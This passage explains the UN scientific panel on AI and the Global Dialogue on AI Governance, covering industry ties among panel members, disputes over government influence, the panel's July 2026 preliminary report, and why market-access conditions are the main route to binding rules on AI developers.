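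Industry is also represented on the UN's AI panel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN* identifies two nominees as employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. This is one outlet's claim, and ties to a donor would not show that a member had changed a finding.

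Countries also disagreed about whom the panel should answer to. Developing countries wanted governments to help guide its administration and have more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, had negotiated for the developing countries. Both sides had reasonable fears, since governments might suppress inconvenient findings, but for many people abroad, a government is the only representative with formal standing at the UN.

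The UN scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a few days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) includes the panel's warning that clear evidence may arrive too late for governments to act on it. The Dialogue's co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia, not from the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. In November, the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) described new co-chairs planning the next Dialogue.

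Neither body can make a rule that binds a developer. A government that wants a binding rule has to make compliance a condition of access to its own market, and most markets are small. If a country provides 0.1 per cent of a developer's $10 billion in revenue, the developer would rather lose that $10 million than spend $50 million on tests the country demands. Fifty such countries with the same rule would put $500 million at stake, and they can at least start negotiating one through the Dialogue.
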